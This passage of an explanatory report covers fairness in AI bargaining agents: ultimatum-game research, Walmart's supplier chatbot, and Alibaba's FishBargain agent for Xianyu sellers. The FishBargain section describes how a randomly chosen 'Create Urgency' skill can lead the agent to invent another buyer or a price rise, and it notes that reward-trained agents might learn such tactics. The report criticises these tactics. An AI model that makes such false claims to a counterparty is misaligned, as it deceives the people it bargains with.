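# Fairness standards for AI agents that bargain with people

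## How bargaining divides a gain, and what people count as fair

AI bargaining agents are programs that negotiate prices and terms on someone else's behalf. Walmart uses one with its suppliers, the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu has one for private sellers, and some online shops let customers haggle with a chatbot. The other party is often a person. A fairness standard would settle what an agent must disclose to that person, which tactics it may not use, and how much of the gain it may take. Experimenters have spent four decades measuring how bad an offer must be before people reject it as unfair. The hardest question is whether an agent may use those measurements to offer people the least they will accept. The answer depends a good deal on what "fair" means in a bargain, and people use the word for several different things.

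Suppose the seller of a used bike would accept as little as $40 and the buyer would pay as much as $100. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept, counting only the bike and the money. The $60 between them is the surplus, and the agreed price divides it. At $55, the seller gains $15 and the buyer gains $45. At the midpoint, $70, each gains $30. Both are better off with any price between $40 and $100 than with no deal, so their wish to trade doesn't determine which of those prices they agree on. Each also has a reason not to reveal their limit, because a seller who learns that the buyer would pay $100 has little reason to settle for $70.

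If the seller has an agent bargain on their behalf, the seller is the agent's principal and the buyer is its counterparty.

### The ultimatum game

Economists study how people divide a surplus in its simplest form with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982. One person, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. There is no second round. The game resembles the end of haggling, when the seller names a final price and the buyer pays or leaves.

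If players cared only about money, a responder would accept one cent rather than nothing. The proposer, expecting this, would offer one cent and keep the rest. Likewise, a bike seller with one final offer to make would ask for $99.99 and get it.

In practice, proposers in ultimatum games offer an average of 40% of the pie, according to *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2025), a 2004 meta-analysis, since put online again, that pooled 75 results from 37 papers. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) reports that responders in that analysis refused 16% of positive offers. The refusal rate is low mostly because proposers seldom make low offers. Of 875 offers in the experiments tabulated in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), 71% gave the responder between 40%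 and 50% of the pie, and under 4% gave less than 20%.

A person's acceptance threshold is the smallest share of the surplus they will take rather than refuse the deal. Since stingy offers are rare, a better way to find this threshold is to ask for it in advance. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, had Canadian students mark which splits of $10 they would accept before they saw any offer. The average minimum ranged from $2.00 to $2.59 across three groups, and more than half of each group would have turned down $1.50. Later work gives similar figures. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, summarise the human results as showing that people often refuse offers below 20%. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses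 to unfair offers*, report that about half of responders refuse an offer of 30%.

When more money is at stake, proposers offer a smaller share and responders refuse low offers less often, though the effect may be smaller than one might guess. Polachek and colleagues describe an experiment by Andersen and others that found this pattern in villages in Northeast India, with 916 participants and sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The sample was modest for this question, and a later review called for larger ones. The basic pattern in games of this kind is among the most solid findings in experimental economics. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, count dozens of replications and conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority.

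The reason people give up $2 to stop a stranger from getting $8 is less settled. Buskens and colleagues tested one obvious explanation, anger, by comparing the ultimatum game with an "impunity" version, in which a responder who refuses loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Proposers chose between an even split and 80:20 without knowing which version they were in. Responders refused 33.3% of the 80:20 offers in the ordinary game and only 6.5% in the impunity version, even though they reported more anger in the impunity version. So most refusals seem to be intended to reduce the proposer's payoff.

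People who refuse low offers may not be doing so out of fairness. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, model a responder who may have two motives: spite, meaning a dislike of the other person being ahead, and a moral habit of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In their model, only spite can produce a refusal, though the moral habit makes a mildly spiteful person stricter. When they fitted the model to experimental data, the people predicted to refuse low offers fell into two types, one that shares generously when free to choose the split and one that shares nothing. A high threshold for accepting offers is therefore poor evidence that a person is fair-minded. The motive hardly matters to an agent that only wants to close the deal, but it matters more to anyone who wants to treat the threshold as a moral claim.

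### A formula for the threshold

Fehr and Schmidt gave the best-known account of these refusals. They assume that a person values their own money but loses something from any gap between their payoff and the other's. With two people, where person i receives x_i and person j receives x_j, person i's satisfaction is

U_i = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0).

The number α measures how much a person dislikes having less than others, and β measures how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β lies between 0 and 1.

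The threshold follows in a few steps. Let the pie be 1 and let the responder's share be s, less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), and refusing is worth 0, because both get nothing and there is no gap. The responder therefore accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

For α = 0.5 this gives 0.5 / 2 = 25%. A quarter of the surplus on the bike is $15, so a buyer with α = 0.5 who knows the seller's floor will pay up to $85. At that price the buyer gains $15 and the seller gains $45, and half of the $30 gap exactly cancels the buyer's gain. At $86 the buyer walks away, even though the bike is worth $14 more to them than the price. The threshold stays below one half however large α becomes, so nobody in the model refuses an even split.

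To match earlier ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population with four values of α, which Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, set out with their shares. Applied to the bike, they give these limits:

| α | Assumed share of people | Acceptance threshold | Most the buyer will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | $100 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% | $85 |
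| 1 | 30% | 33% | $80 |
| 4 | 10% | 44% | $73 |

The spread shows what it is worth to know whom one is dealing with. Suppose the seller cares only about money, makes one final offer, and knows these proportions but not which kind of buyer has turned up. The best price is $80. Nine buyers in ten accept it, and the seller's average gain is $36. Now suppose the seller can read each buyer's α. Fehr and Schmidt prove that a proposer who knows the responder's α, and whose own β is below 0.5, offers exactly the threshold. The seller asks $100, $85, $80 or $73 as the case may be, every sale goes through, and the average gain rises to nearly $47. Buyers' average gain falls from $18 to about $13. Part of the seller's improvement is real, since no deal is lost to a misjudged offer, and the rest comes out of the buyers' pockets. (A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half regardless.)

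The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the evidence on α is less consistent. Nunnari and Pozzi collected 145 estimates and found an average of 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.64, which implies a threshold between 19% and 28%. But about 40% of the individual estimates were zero or negative, and the results vary with the task and the participants. An agent that assumed α = 0.5 for everyone would often be wrong about the person it was bargaining with.

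Competition among responders can eliminate the threshold. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which several responders faced one proposer, and the deal went through if any of them accepted. By the fifth round, the average threshold was under 5% of the surplus, and 71% of responders had set theirs at zero. Their sense of fairness need not have changed. A lone buyer who refuses to pay $95 for the bike prevents the sale, but if four other buyers are keen, the seller can sell it to one of them instead.

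### When nobody can see the surplus

In laboratory experiments both players usually know how much there is to divide, but the bike buyer does not know about the $40. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2024), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, ran an experiment much like the bike sale. A good was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30, and the buyer made one take-it-or-leave-it price offer. Across sessions they varied who knew the other side's figure. When both players knew, the gap between the buyer's and the seller's share of the surplus averaged about 10 percentage points, counting refused offers as no gap. It was about 20 points when only one player knew and about 25 when neither did.

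Some of this happened because buyers who valued the good at 90 bid as if it were worth 70 to them, and sellers who could not tell the difference accepted. Sellers were also more willing to accept a poor split when the buyer could not have known how poor it was, so intentions seem to matter, and the Fehr–Schmidt formula does not account for them. Huang and colleagues report that the formula poorly predicts how behaviour changed with information. Its 25% figure is best read as describing people who can see how much of the gain they are being denied, and most customers, who cannot see this, will accept less.

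Bargainers look instead at the haggling itself. *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) examined records of real bargaining, including over used cars, homes, insurance claims, eBay listings and auto-rickshaw rides, and found that people favour an offer halfway between the last two. The other side accepts such offers more often and walks away from them less. An earlier version, *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), suggests this is because the two latest offers can stand in for the ends of the surplus when nobody knows its true size. The rule is sensible but easy to exploit. If the bike seller asks $90 and the buyer bids $50, halfway is $70. If the seller asks $130 and the buyer still bids $50, halfway is $90, and the seller gets $50 of the $60 surplus in what feels like an even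 compromise. Opening with an extreme price so that later offers are judged against it is called anchoring.

### Which prices people call unfair

Shoppers rarely know the lowest price a seller would accept, yet they have firm opinions about prices. The 1986 paper on the student experiment also reports a question that asked executives to imagine being on a hot beach when a friend offers to fetch them a beer and asks the most they would pay. The median answer was $2.65 if the beer came from a fancy resort hotel and $1.50 if it came from a run-down grocery store. The beer and the beach were the same in both cases, so many people would have refused a grocery-store beer at a price below what the beer was worth to them.

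*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) examines what people compare a price with when they judge whether it is fair. It reports telephone surveys in which people in Toronto and Vancouver rated the conduct of imaginary shops, landlords and employers. In the most famous question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% called this unfair. But 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to add 30 cents to the price of a head of lettuce after its wholesale cost rose by 30 cents.

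The paper explains this by giving both sides an entitlement. Customers are entitled to a reference price, usually the last price they paid or the going rate, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may pass on a loss, but it may not increase its profit by charging more than the reference price. The rule also doesn't require the firm to split gains evenly with customers. When a factory's costs fell by $20 a table and it didn't change the price, 53% of respondents had no objection.

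When people judge whether a price rise is fair, the reason for it can matter more than the harm it does. In one survey question, a landlord whose costs have gone up raises the rent of a tenant on a fixed income, who will have to move out. Three-quarters of respondents accepted this. In another, a landlord adds $40 a month after learning that the tenant has taken a job close to the house and is unlikely to leave. This tenant keeps the house, but 91% called the increase unfair. The second landlord has found out that the tenant's reservation price has risen and has charged for it. Respondents also disliked a manager who asked four qualified candidates for the lowest salary each would accept and hired the cheapest, which 64% called unfair. The second landlord and the manager are the survey's closest examples of what an agent does when it looks for the worst terms a person will accept and offers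 those.

These findings have limits. The questions concerned firms, and people may give more latitude to a private seller haggling over a bike. Kahneman and colleagues note that people seem content for an owner to take the best price for a house or a painting, which the buyer could resell. They also define "fair" as what a substantial majority thinks is fair, without claiming that the majority is right. Reference prices also change, and people can stop objecting to a practice they first resented once it becomes normal, so a survey taken after personalised offers become widespread might produce different results.

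### Four things "fair" can mean

A complaint that a bargain was unfair may be about any of four things, and the bike shows how far apart they are.

One standard is an even division of the surplus. By this standard, $70 is fair and $95 is not, whatever the two of them said to each other. The standard is exact but very hard to check, because hardly anyone outside a laboratory knows both reservation prices.

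Honest dealing is about what the parties say. Suppose the seller gets $70 by falsely claiming that another buyer is coming at noon. This is false urgency, an untrue claim that the item or the price will soon be gone, and it makes the deal dishonest although the split is even. But a seller who answers every question truthfully and refuses to go below $95 has dealt honestly and taken $55 of the $60. A transcript and a few facts are enough to find a breach of honesty. Honesty alone did not satisfy the people in the telephone surveys, though. The second landlord told no lies, and Kahneman and colleagues remark that many acts that are "not obviously dishonest" still strike people as exploitation.

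A seller can also harm a buyer by staying silent, without saying anything false. Suppose the frame has a crack, the buyer does not ask about it, and they settle on $70. A buyer who knew of the crack would have paid at most $60, so the sale leaves this buyer $10 worse off than no deal. The sale lacks free and informed consent, which requires that the counterparty understood what they were agreeing to and could reasonably have said no. How reasonably someone could have said no is a matter of degree. The tenant with the new job understood the rent increase and was free to move, but not easily.

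Whether a dealer treats similar customers alike can only be judged by comparing several deals. Suppose a dealer has two identical bikes with a floor of $40 each, and two buyers with ceilings of $100 and $140. If both pay $70, they are treated alike, but the first gets half of the surplus on their bike and the second gets 70%. If the dealer splits each surplus evenly, the first pays $70 and the second pays $90. Whenever ceilings differ, the dealer cannot both charge equal prices and split each surplus evenly. Someone has to decide whether a higher ceiling is a relevant difference between customers. The survey answers suggest that most people think it is not, at least when the ceiling is high because the customer is stuck. Personalised pricing uses data about each customer to set a different price for each, and customers cannot detect it from their own receipts alone.

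Suppose an agent selling a bike works out that one buyer will pay at most $85, and asks for $85. The agent can pass the honesty test, and it may also pass the consent test if the buyer knows the bike and has other bikes to look at. It fails the test of even division. If the next buyer gets the same bike for $73 because the agent expects more resistance, it also fails the test of like treatment.

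## Walmart's chatbot negotiations with its suppliers

Since 2021 Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum, a California company, to renegotiate contracts with some of its smaller suppliers. Walmart is the chatbot's principal, and the counterparties are people at firms that supply goods such as shopping carts and office supplies. This is the best-documented business deployment of an AI bargaining agent, though most of the documentation comes from Walmart and Pactum.

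Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with one by one. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often with no negotiation. Hiring more buyers would have cost more than the extra negotiations could bring in. The chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the article, revived the project at Walmart International, and the article is partly a guide for companies that want to copy it.

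### How the chatbot bargains

Walmart's staff make most of the decisions before a supplier sees the first message. Fortune (2021) describes how the buyer sets its targets, the limits it won't cross and the concessions it would trade for each gain. Together these form a value function, which scores every possible contract by its worth to the buyer. When price is at issue, the system also estimates the buyer's reservation price from past purchases and commodity costs. The chatbot then sends the supplier arguments and proposals, and the supplier can accept a proposal, reject it or make a counteroffer. Anything outside the limits goes to the buyer's staff, according to Pactum's product page *Capture savings*.

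The first version of the chatbot followed a structured script. Walmart's buyers supplied the scenarios, and its lawyers made sure that the script and the resulting contract met company policy. Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table* quotes a later account in which Pactum's language models analyse purchase requests but do not write new contract clauses. Approved wording makes the chatbot less likely to invent a rival bid or a deadline, but the approved arguments may still be false.

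Bargaining over several terms at once can leave both sides better off. Suppose Walmart buys $100,000 of carts a year from a small firm and pays ten days after each invoice. Each extra day before payment is worth $15 a year to Walmart but costs the supplier $40, because the supplier pays more to borrow. If Walmart asks for 25 more days and offers nothing in return, it gains $375 and the supplier loses $1,000. If Walmart also promises 60 days' notice before ending the contract, the promise costs it $200 in lost flexibility but is worth $1,500 to the supplier, who can plan around it. With both changes, Walmart gains $175 and the supplier gains $500.

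If the chatbot knew the supplier's figures, it could ask for 37 more days instead. Walmart's gain would rise to $355 and the supplier's would fall to $20. The surplus would shrink from $675 to $375, because every added day costs the supplier more than it gains Walmart. So an agent that looks for the worst terms a supplier will accept can shrink the surplus as well as take more of it, at least when it bargains over payment dates.

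Pactum's founders did not aim to split gains evenly. Fortune traces the idea to co-founder Martin Rand's studies under Chris Voss, a former FBI negotiator who warns that splitting the difference can leave both sides dissatisfied.

### What the pilot found

The pilot began in Canada in January 2021 and lasted three months. It covered goods that Walmart uses rather than sells, such as carts and fleet services. Walmart wanted either a discount for paying early or more time to pay the full price. In exchange, it offered to give up its right to end a contract immediately without cause and instead give 30, 60 or 90 days' written notice. It also offered some suppliers a chance to sell it more products or larger volumes in return for a price cut.

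Walmart invited about 100 suppliers, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with about 57 of them (64%) in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated, and payment terms lengthened to an average of 35 days. Walmart's target was agreement with 20% of suppliers, the rate at which it estimated the project would pay for itself, so beating the target is little evidence of how suppliers fared.

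After the pilot, Walmart revised the scripts and extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. According to the Harvard Business Review article, the system later reached agreements with 68% of the suppliers approached, with average savings of 3%. These rates may not hold for suppliers in general. For the pilot, Walmart's buyers picked suppliers whose payment terms left clear room for improvement, and they considered which ones would welcome a chance to negotiate.

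If a 3% saving comes entirely from a price cut, a small supplier with a 6% profit margin loses half its profit on those sales, unless larger orders or a safer contract make up for it. The article gives Walmart's average savings but doesn't estimate what the new notice periods and sales opportunities were worth to suppliers. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how the agreements divided the surplus.

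### Where procurement agents stand in 2026

The Harvard Business Review article reported that Walmart had begun using the system for transport rates, some goods for resale and some mid-sized suppliers. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, reports that Walmart's AI also negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used partly autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts.

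Pactum now sells more than a negotiating chatbot. Gartner's *Pactum AI*, a product listing updated in May 2026, describes a system that takes in purchase requests, checks them against company policy, finds opportunities to negotiate, and settles prices and terms with suppliers autonomously. In October Pactum (2026) added an agent to handle incoming purchase requests. The company's website still lists Walmart as a customer, among more than 50 large firms with $55 billion of spending under management.

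Several other companies offer competing agents. Liang and Xu (2026) say in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. In September Vertice (2026) launched Ana, an agent that negotiates software purchases, and reported over 4,000 negotiations covering $500 million of spending.

### Do suppliers find it fair?

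The claim that suppliers like the chatbot rests mainly on a 2023 Bloomberg report that about three-quarters of Walmart's suppliers preferred negotiating with it to negotiating with a person. Other outlets repeated the figure, including Fox Business in *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* presents it as Walmart's own finding. Pactum now advertises a higher figure, 82%, and says that 90% of suppliers called it the easiest negotiation they had ever had. These figures are reported without the number of suppliers asked, the response rate or the wording of the question.

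In interviews after the pilot, 83% of suppliers described the system as easy to use, but Walmart interviewed only suppliers that had reached a deal. Even if it interviewed all 57 of them, 83% is about 47 suppliers, or 53% of those who took part. The 32 participants that didn't reach a deal might have liked the system too, or they might have refused because they found the terms insulting. If the 75% figure also left out suppliers without a deal, it would represent only about half of the suppliers approached, since 75% of 68% is 51%.

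The ease-of-use figure originally covered only successful negotiations, but later reports dropped that restriction. PYMNTS quotes a Pactum press release as saying that 83% of suppliers find the chatbot easy to use. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, published by ASCM, a trade association for supply chain managers, gives the figure as "more than 80% of suppliers". Other results also changed, and ProcureCon, a conference organiser, reported payment terms averaging 35 days as an extension of 35 days.

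Walmart and Pactum both benefit if suppliers expect to enjoy the process. Pactum also charges a fee for each successful negotiation, according to Fortune, so it earns more when suppliers agree to a deal. These incentives don't make the numbers false, but a small supplier answering questions from a huge customer or that customer's contractor has a good reason to be polite.

A preference for the chatbot could mean several things. The suppliers in the pilot liked being able to make counteroffers and to think at their own pace. Ben Garisto, president of the bakery-equipment maker MIWE, pointed out that suppliers often don't get the questions in advance in a face-to-face negotiation. These advantages bear on consent, because someone with several days to consider an offer can more easily refuse it. Some suppliers still wanted to meet in person. Others found the script wordy and disliked being unable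 to return to an earlier step.

A supplier's satisfaction with the chatbot doesn't show that the terms were fair. The supplier may enjoy a quick, polite negotiation and still get less than a human buyer would have conceded. In Anthropic's Project Deal, an experiment in which AI agents traded for people, participants did not notice when they got worse deals. Many of Walmart's small suppliers had also never negotiated with one of its human buyers, so it isn't clear what they were comparing the chatbot with.

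Experiments suggest that a buyer may have to choose between good terms and satisfied suppliers. *Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments on bargaining between suppliers and chatbot buyers, two with business students and one with professional negotiators. A competitive chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, while a collaborative one earned more trust and satisfaction. Suppliers may have been happier with the collaborative chatbot because of its manner, the money they kept, or both.

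A better survey would include every supplier Walmart invited and ask about the terms as well as the experience. Better still, Walmart could randomly assign similar suppliers to the chatbot or a human buyer and compare the contracts. Walmart probably already has much of the necessary data. Pactum says its system records every offer, counteroffer and decision, and its dashboard shows which suppliers declined.

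### A very large buyer and very small suppliers

Walmart already had much more bargaining power than these suppliers before it used a chatbot. If a cart maker sells 40% of its output to Walmart, losing the contract could ruin it, whereas Walmart can buy carts from someone else. The cart maker's reservation price is therefore low, and an offer just above it may still be poor. Competing suppliers weaken its position further, much as competing responders in the ultimatum game drove acceptance thresholds close to zero.

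One of Walmart's main concessions was to limit its own right to drop suppliers without cause. Suppliers who agreed to wait longer for their money could get protection from sudden termination. This protection was valuable to them, but the more one-sided the original contract is, the more a buyer can demand in return for softening it.

Defenders of the system can reply that Walmart previously did not negotiate with these suppliers at all. In a book version of the article, Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues say that standard terms were not the best arrangement "for the company or its suppliers". This is a good argument, because a human buyer would never have called most of these firms, so a supplier that wanted 90 days' notice had little chance of getting it. Nearly nine in ten of the firms invited chose to take part, and about a third of those walked away without a deal.

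The reply works less well for suppliers who benefited from being ignored. A firm that Walmart paid within ten days had no reason to want to discuss payment terms, and Walmart selected suppliers because it saw room to improve its own terms. Most people in Kahneman and colleagues' surveys objected to that kind of change, though businesses may expect harder bargaining from each other.

If the suppliers who refused kept their old contracts and Walmart treated them as before, refusing was safe, and the 57 agreements are decent evidence that the suppliers who agreed expected to gain. If Walmart's buyers later replaced some of those who refused, the suppliers who agreed were choosing under a threat, whether or not the chatbot mentioned it. The Harvard Business Review article doesn't report which happened. Consumer law would not settle the matter, because businesses generally owe each other looser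 duties than they owe consumers. In an article excerpted in MH&L News (2025), the management professor Elena Revilla and the supply chain researcher Maria Jesus Saenz call on companies to tell suppliers when they use AI and how they use suppliers' data.

Suppliers can push back against a chatbot. In *AI and Procurement*, a field experiment with a trading company on an online platform, suppliers quoted higher wholesale prices to chatbot buyers than to human ones when the buyer gave no sign of using a smart algorithm to choose its supplier. Shen and Jin (2024), in *Bargaining with algorithms*, found in five studies, some of them on business deals, that people adjusted their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm, because they thought it was precise and well informed about the market. Suppliers may therefore push hard against a machine they think is simple and give way to one they think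 knows the market. If so, a large buyer could gain when suppliers believe its chatbot is well informed, even if the chatbot's estimates are poor.

Suppliers may also get their own agents, but cheap ones might not help them much. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than sellers in negotiations between equally capable agents.

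### People against an LLM supplier

Walmart's figures don't show who gained more from each deal because the suppliers' costs are private, but researchers can assign costs in a laboratory experiment. In Chen and Huang's 2026 experiment, *Haggling with a bot*, people played retailers and bargained over wholesale price and order quantity with suppliers run by a large language model (LLM). *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports that under most conditions the results resembled those of earlier experiments between people.

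The exception arose when the retailers bore the inventory risk and the two sides could only exchange structured offers. The LLM suppliers then obtained higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus. Inventory risk is the risk of being left with unsold goods. Suppose a retailer orders 100 jackets at $60 each and sells them for $100 each. If all 100 sell, the retailer makes $4,000. If only 60 sell, it makes nothing, while the supplier still gets its $6,000.

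People handle the risk of unsold stock badly even when they bargain with each other. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Inventory Risk in Supply Chains*, an experiment with human retailers and suppliers, found that whichever side paid for unsold stock always earned less than the other, contrary to standard theory. It attributes much of this gap to anchoring. So the LLM suppliers in Chen and Huang's experiment did best against people who were already in a weak position. The ban on free text may have mattered because retailers who can send only numbers cannot explain that they need a lower price to cover stock they may not sell.

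Walmart's pilot had some of the same features, but the machine was the buyer. The human suppliers had to follow a script, although they could make counteroffers. Structured offers may not always favour the machine. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which both sides were LLMs, and removing free text shifted surplus towards the buyer with some of OpenAI's models and towards the seller with some of Google's. How patient each agent was told to be had a larger effect, accounting for 90% of the variation in surplus division that the experiment could explain. A company can change that instruction with one line of text, which its suppliers don't see.

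According to Liang and Xu, Chen and Huang's LLM suppliers also had to be told the lowest profit to accept before they bargained stably. In Liang and Xu's own experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. Companies therefore have a strong reason to give their agents firm limits, and Pactum advertises rules and thresholds that set such limits for the buyer's agent.

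A buyer could also set a limit on the supplier's behalf, for example by capping the total discount it will take from a small firm in a year. It might do so out of self-interest. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* describes a scenario from a World Economic Forum article in which an agent renegotiates contracts exactly as designed but pushes a critical supplier into collapse, which disrupts the buyer's own supply chain. Modern Retail (2026) reports that with some newer retail agents, a human steps in when a supplier is angry or keeps refusing, but this safeguard would miss a supplier that quietly accepts a ruinous discount.

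## Xianyu's bargaining agent for private sellers

Alibaba built a bargaining agent for private sellers on Xianyu, the largest marketplace in China for second-hand goods sold between consumers, according to Alibaba Group's *China's leading idle goods marketplace and lifestyle community*. Used goods have no standard price, so buyers and sellers usually haggle in a chat window, and the agent takes over the seller's side of the chat. It writes its own messages, whereas Walmart's first chatbot followed a script that company lawyers had checked. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's design, which includes a set of persuasive techniques and aims to help sellers get "the highest possible price". Thousands of Xianyu sellers have tested the agent.

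### Why private sellers might want an agent

Suppose a seller offers a guitar for 300 yuan, about $40, and would accept 220. A buyer who would pay up to 280 asks about it at noon. The seller is at work and doesn't answer until nine in the evening, and by then the buyer has lost interest. The delay has cost them a combined surplus of 60 yuan.

Kong and colleagues name late replies and poor negotiating skills as the main reasons private sellers struggle to bargain. Xianyu's engineers had already worked on these problems. They built an automatic reply system because sellers often answered late and unevenly, according to Xianyu Technology's *How Xianyu Boosted Sales with an AI-Powered Auto-Reply Chatbot*. Another Xianyu Technology post, *Design and Impact of a Chat Assistant for E‑commerce Negotiation and Greeting*, reports that price negotiation makes up 30% to 40% of chat content and that sellers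 who chat more also sell more, though that may partly be because desirable items attract more conversation. More direct evidence comes from the assistant described in that post, which wrote friendly greetings and bargaining messages and raised reply and conversion rates by 4%.

An agent can also help someone who hates haggling and would otherwise take the first low offer. But the buyer on Xianyu is often a private person too, and may be just as busy and inexperienced as the seller. If only the seller has an agent, the agent may create an imbalance where there was none.

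### How FishBargain writes a reply

A part called the price extractor first works out what the buyer is offering. Buyers may name a figure or ask for a percentage off, and LLMs have trouble keeping track of prices, so the extractor does the arithmetic step by step. If the guitar buyer asks for 20% off, the extractor records an offer of 240 yuan.

The policy planner, an LLM, then chooses one of seven actions. It can accept a deal, propose a price, counter with a new price, hint at a new price without naming one, refuse to go lower, make small talk or answer a question about the item. Kong and colleagues also prompt it to consider what the buyer might do next, which they call bi-directional thinking.

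If the action needs a price, the system draws one at random from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at a lower and an upper bound. The draw depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's floor, though Kong and colleagues don't give the formula for the bounds. As long as the lower bound is at or above the floor, the agent cannot propose a price that the seller would refuse. The LLM still decides when to accept the buyer's price.

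FishBargain aims for a high price, but it makes no estimate of the buyer's reservation price or acceptance threshold.

Finally, another LLM prompt generates the message. LLMs tend to repeat themselves when they perform the same action several times, so the system also gives the generator a "language skill" to use. The researchers had LLMs compile the skills from real negotiations, so the menu partly reflects what human sellers already do. The planner picks the action to suit the conversation, but it picks the skill at random each turn. Most of the skills call for facts that the agent may not have:

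| Language skill | What it tells the agent to do | What the agent must know to do it honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Stress the item's value, quality or bottom price | The item's condition and the seller's real floor |
| Added Value | Offer extras such as gifts or free shipping | What the seller has agreed to provide |
| Emotional Strategy | Win the buyer over with humour, complaints or appeals to identity | Who the seller is |
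| Compare the Market | Show the item's advantages over others on sale | The price and quality of similar items |
| Transaction Guarantee | Promise a secure sale and good after-sales service | What the seller will do if something goes wrong |
| Create Urgency | Remind the buyer that the item may sell soon or the price may rise | Who else is interested, and whether the seller plans to raise the price |
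| Chat | Reply without any technique | Nothing extra |

### How a random skill becomes a false claim

Suppose nobody else has asked about the guitar. The buyer asks for 20% off, which would be 240 yuan, and the seller would be happy with that. The planner decides to counter anyway, the price draw gives 265, and the skill draw gives Create Urgency. The generator has to ask for 265 yuan and make the buyer hurry. It might write that another buyer is coming to see the guitar tonight, so the price is good only until then. The buyer had planned to offer 250 but pays 265.

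The generator works from the item's description, the conversation so far, the action, the skill and the price. These inputs don't include how many people are interested, so it cannot check its claim about demand. A cautious model could write that there is only one guitar and someone else may buy it, which is true of almost any used item. But the skill also encourages the agent to warn that the price may rise, and the seller may have no plans to raise it.

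Kong and colleagues don't report how often the agent made false claims, but it must receive this instruction often. If all seven skills are equally likely, an agent that sends five messages, about the average in their tests, will draw Create Urgency at least once in 54% of conversations (1 − (6/7)⁵).

Nobody in this example decided to lie. The seller set a minimum price and went to work, and the designers asked only for a reminder. But the message fails the standard of honest dealing, whether or not the law forbids it when a private person is selling, because it misleads the buyer as badly as if the seller had invented the rival.

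FishBargain's false urgency is fairly easy to fix because it comes from one entry on a list, whereas an agent trained by reward might learn it without anyone asking for it. Alibaba could delete the entry, or keep it and let the agent mention only the actual number of people who have asked about an item. Xianyu could count them because it carries the messages. FishBargain already handles prices in a similar way, since the LLM words the counteroffer but doesn't choose the figure.

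### What the tests measured

Kong and colleagues compared the full system with a basic LLM agent and with versions of that agent that had one added component. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to determine at each turn whether the two sides had reached a deal and at what price.

| Version | Success rate | Sale-to-list ratio | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 0.553 | 0.048 | 5.20 |
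| With price extractor | 0.682 | 0.149 | 4.80 |
| With actions | 0.561 | 0.113 | 5.36 |
| With language skills | 0.596 | 0.096 | 5.15 |
| With bi-directional thinking | 0.608 | 0.117 | 5.15 |
| Full system | 0.693 | 0.154 | 4.78 |

The success rate, which is the share of conversations that reached a deal within a set number of turns, rose by 14 percentage points. The price extractor alone produced almost 13 of those points, so keeping track of the buyer's offer seems to have mattered much more than persuasion. The language skills did help when the researchers added them to the basic agent, but the actions, skills and bi-directional thinking together added only about one point to what the extractor achieved. Sellers would therefore probably lose little if Alibaba removed Create Urgency, the riskiest skill, although the tests don't isolate its effect.

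The sale-to-list ratio measures how far the sale price lies above the seller's floor:

(deal price − seller's lowest price) / (seller's listed price − seller's lowest price),

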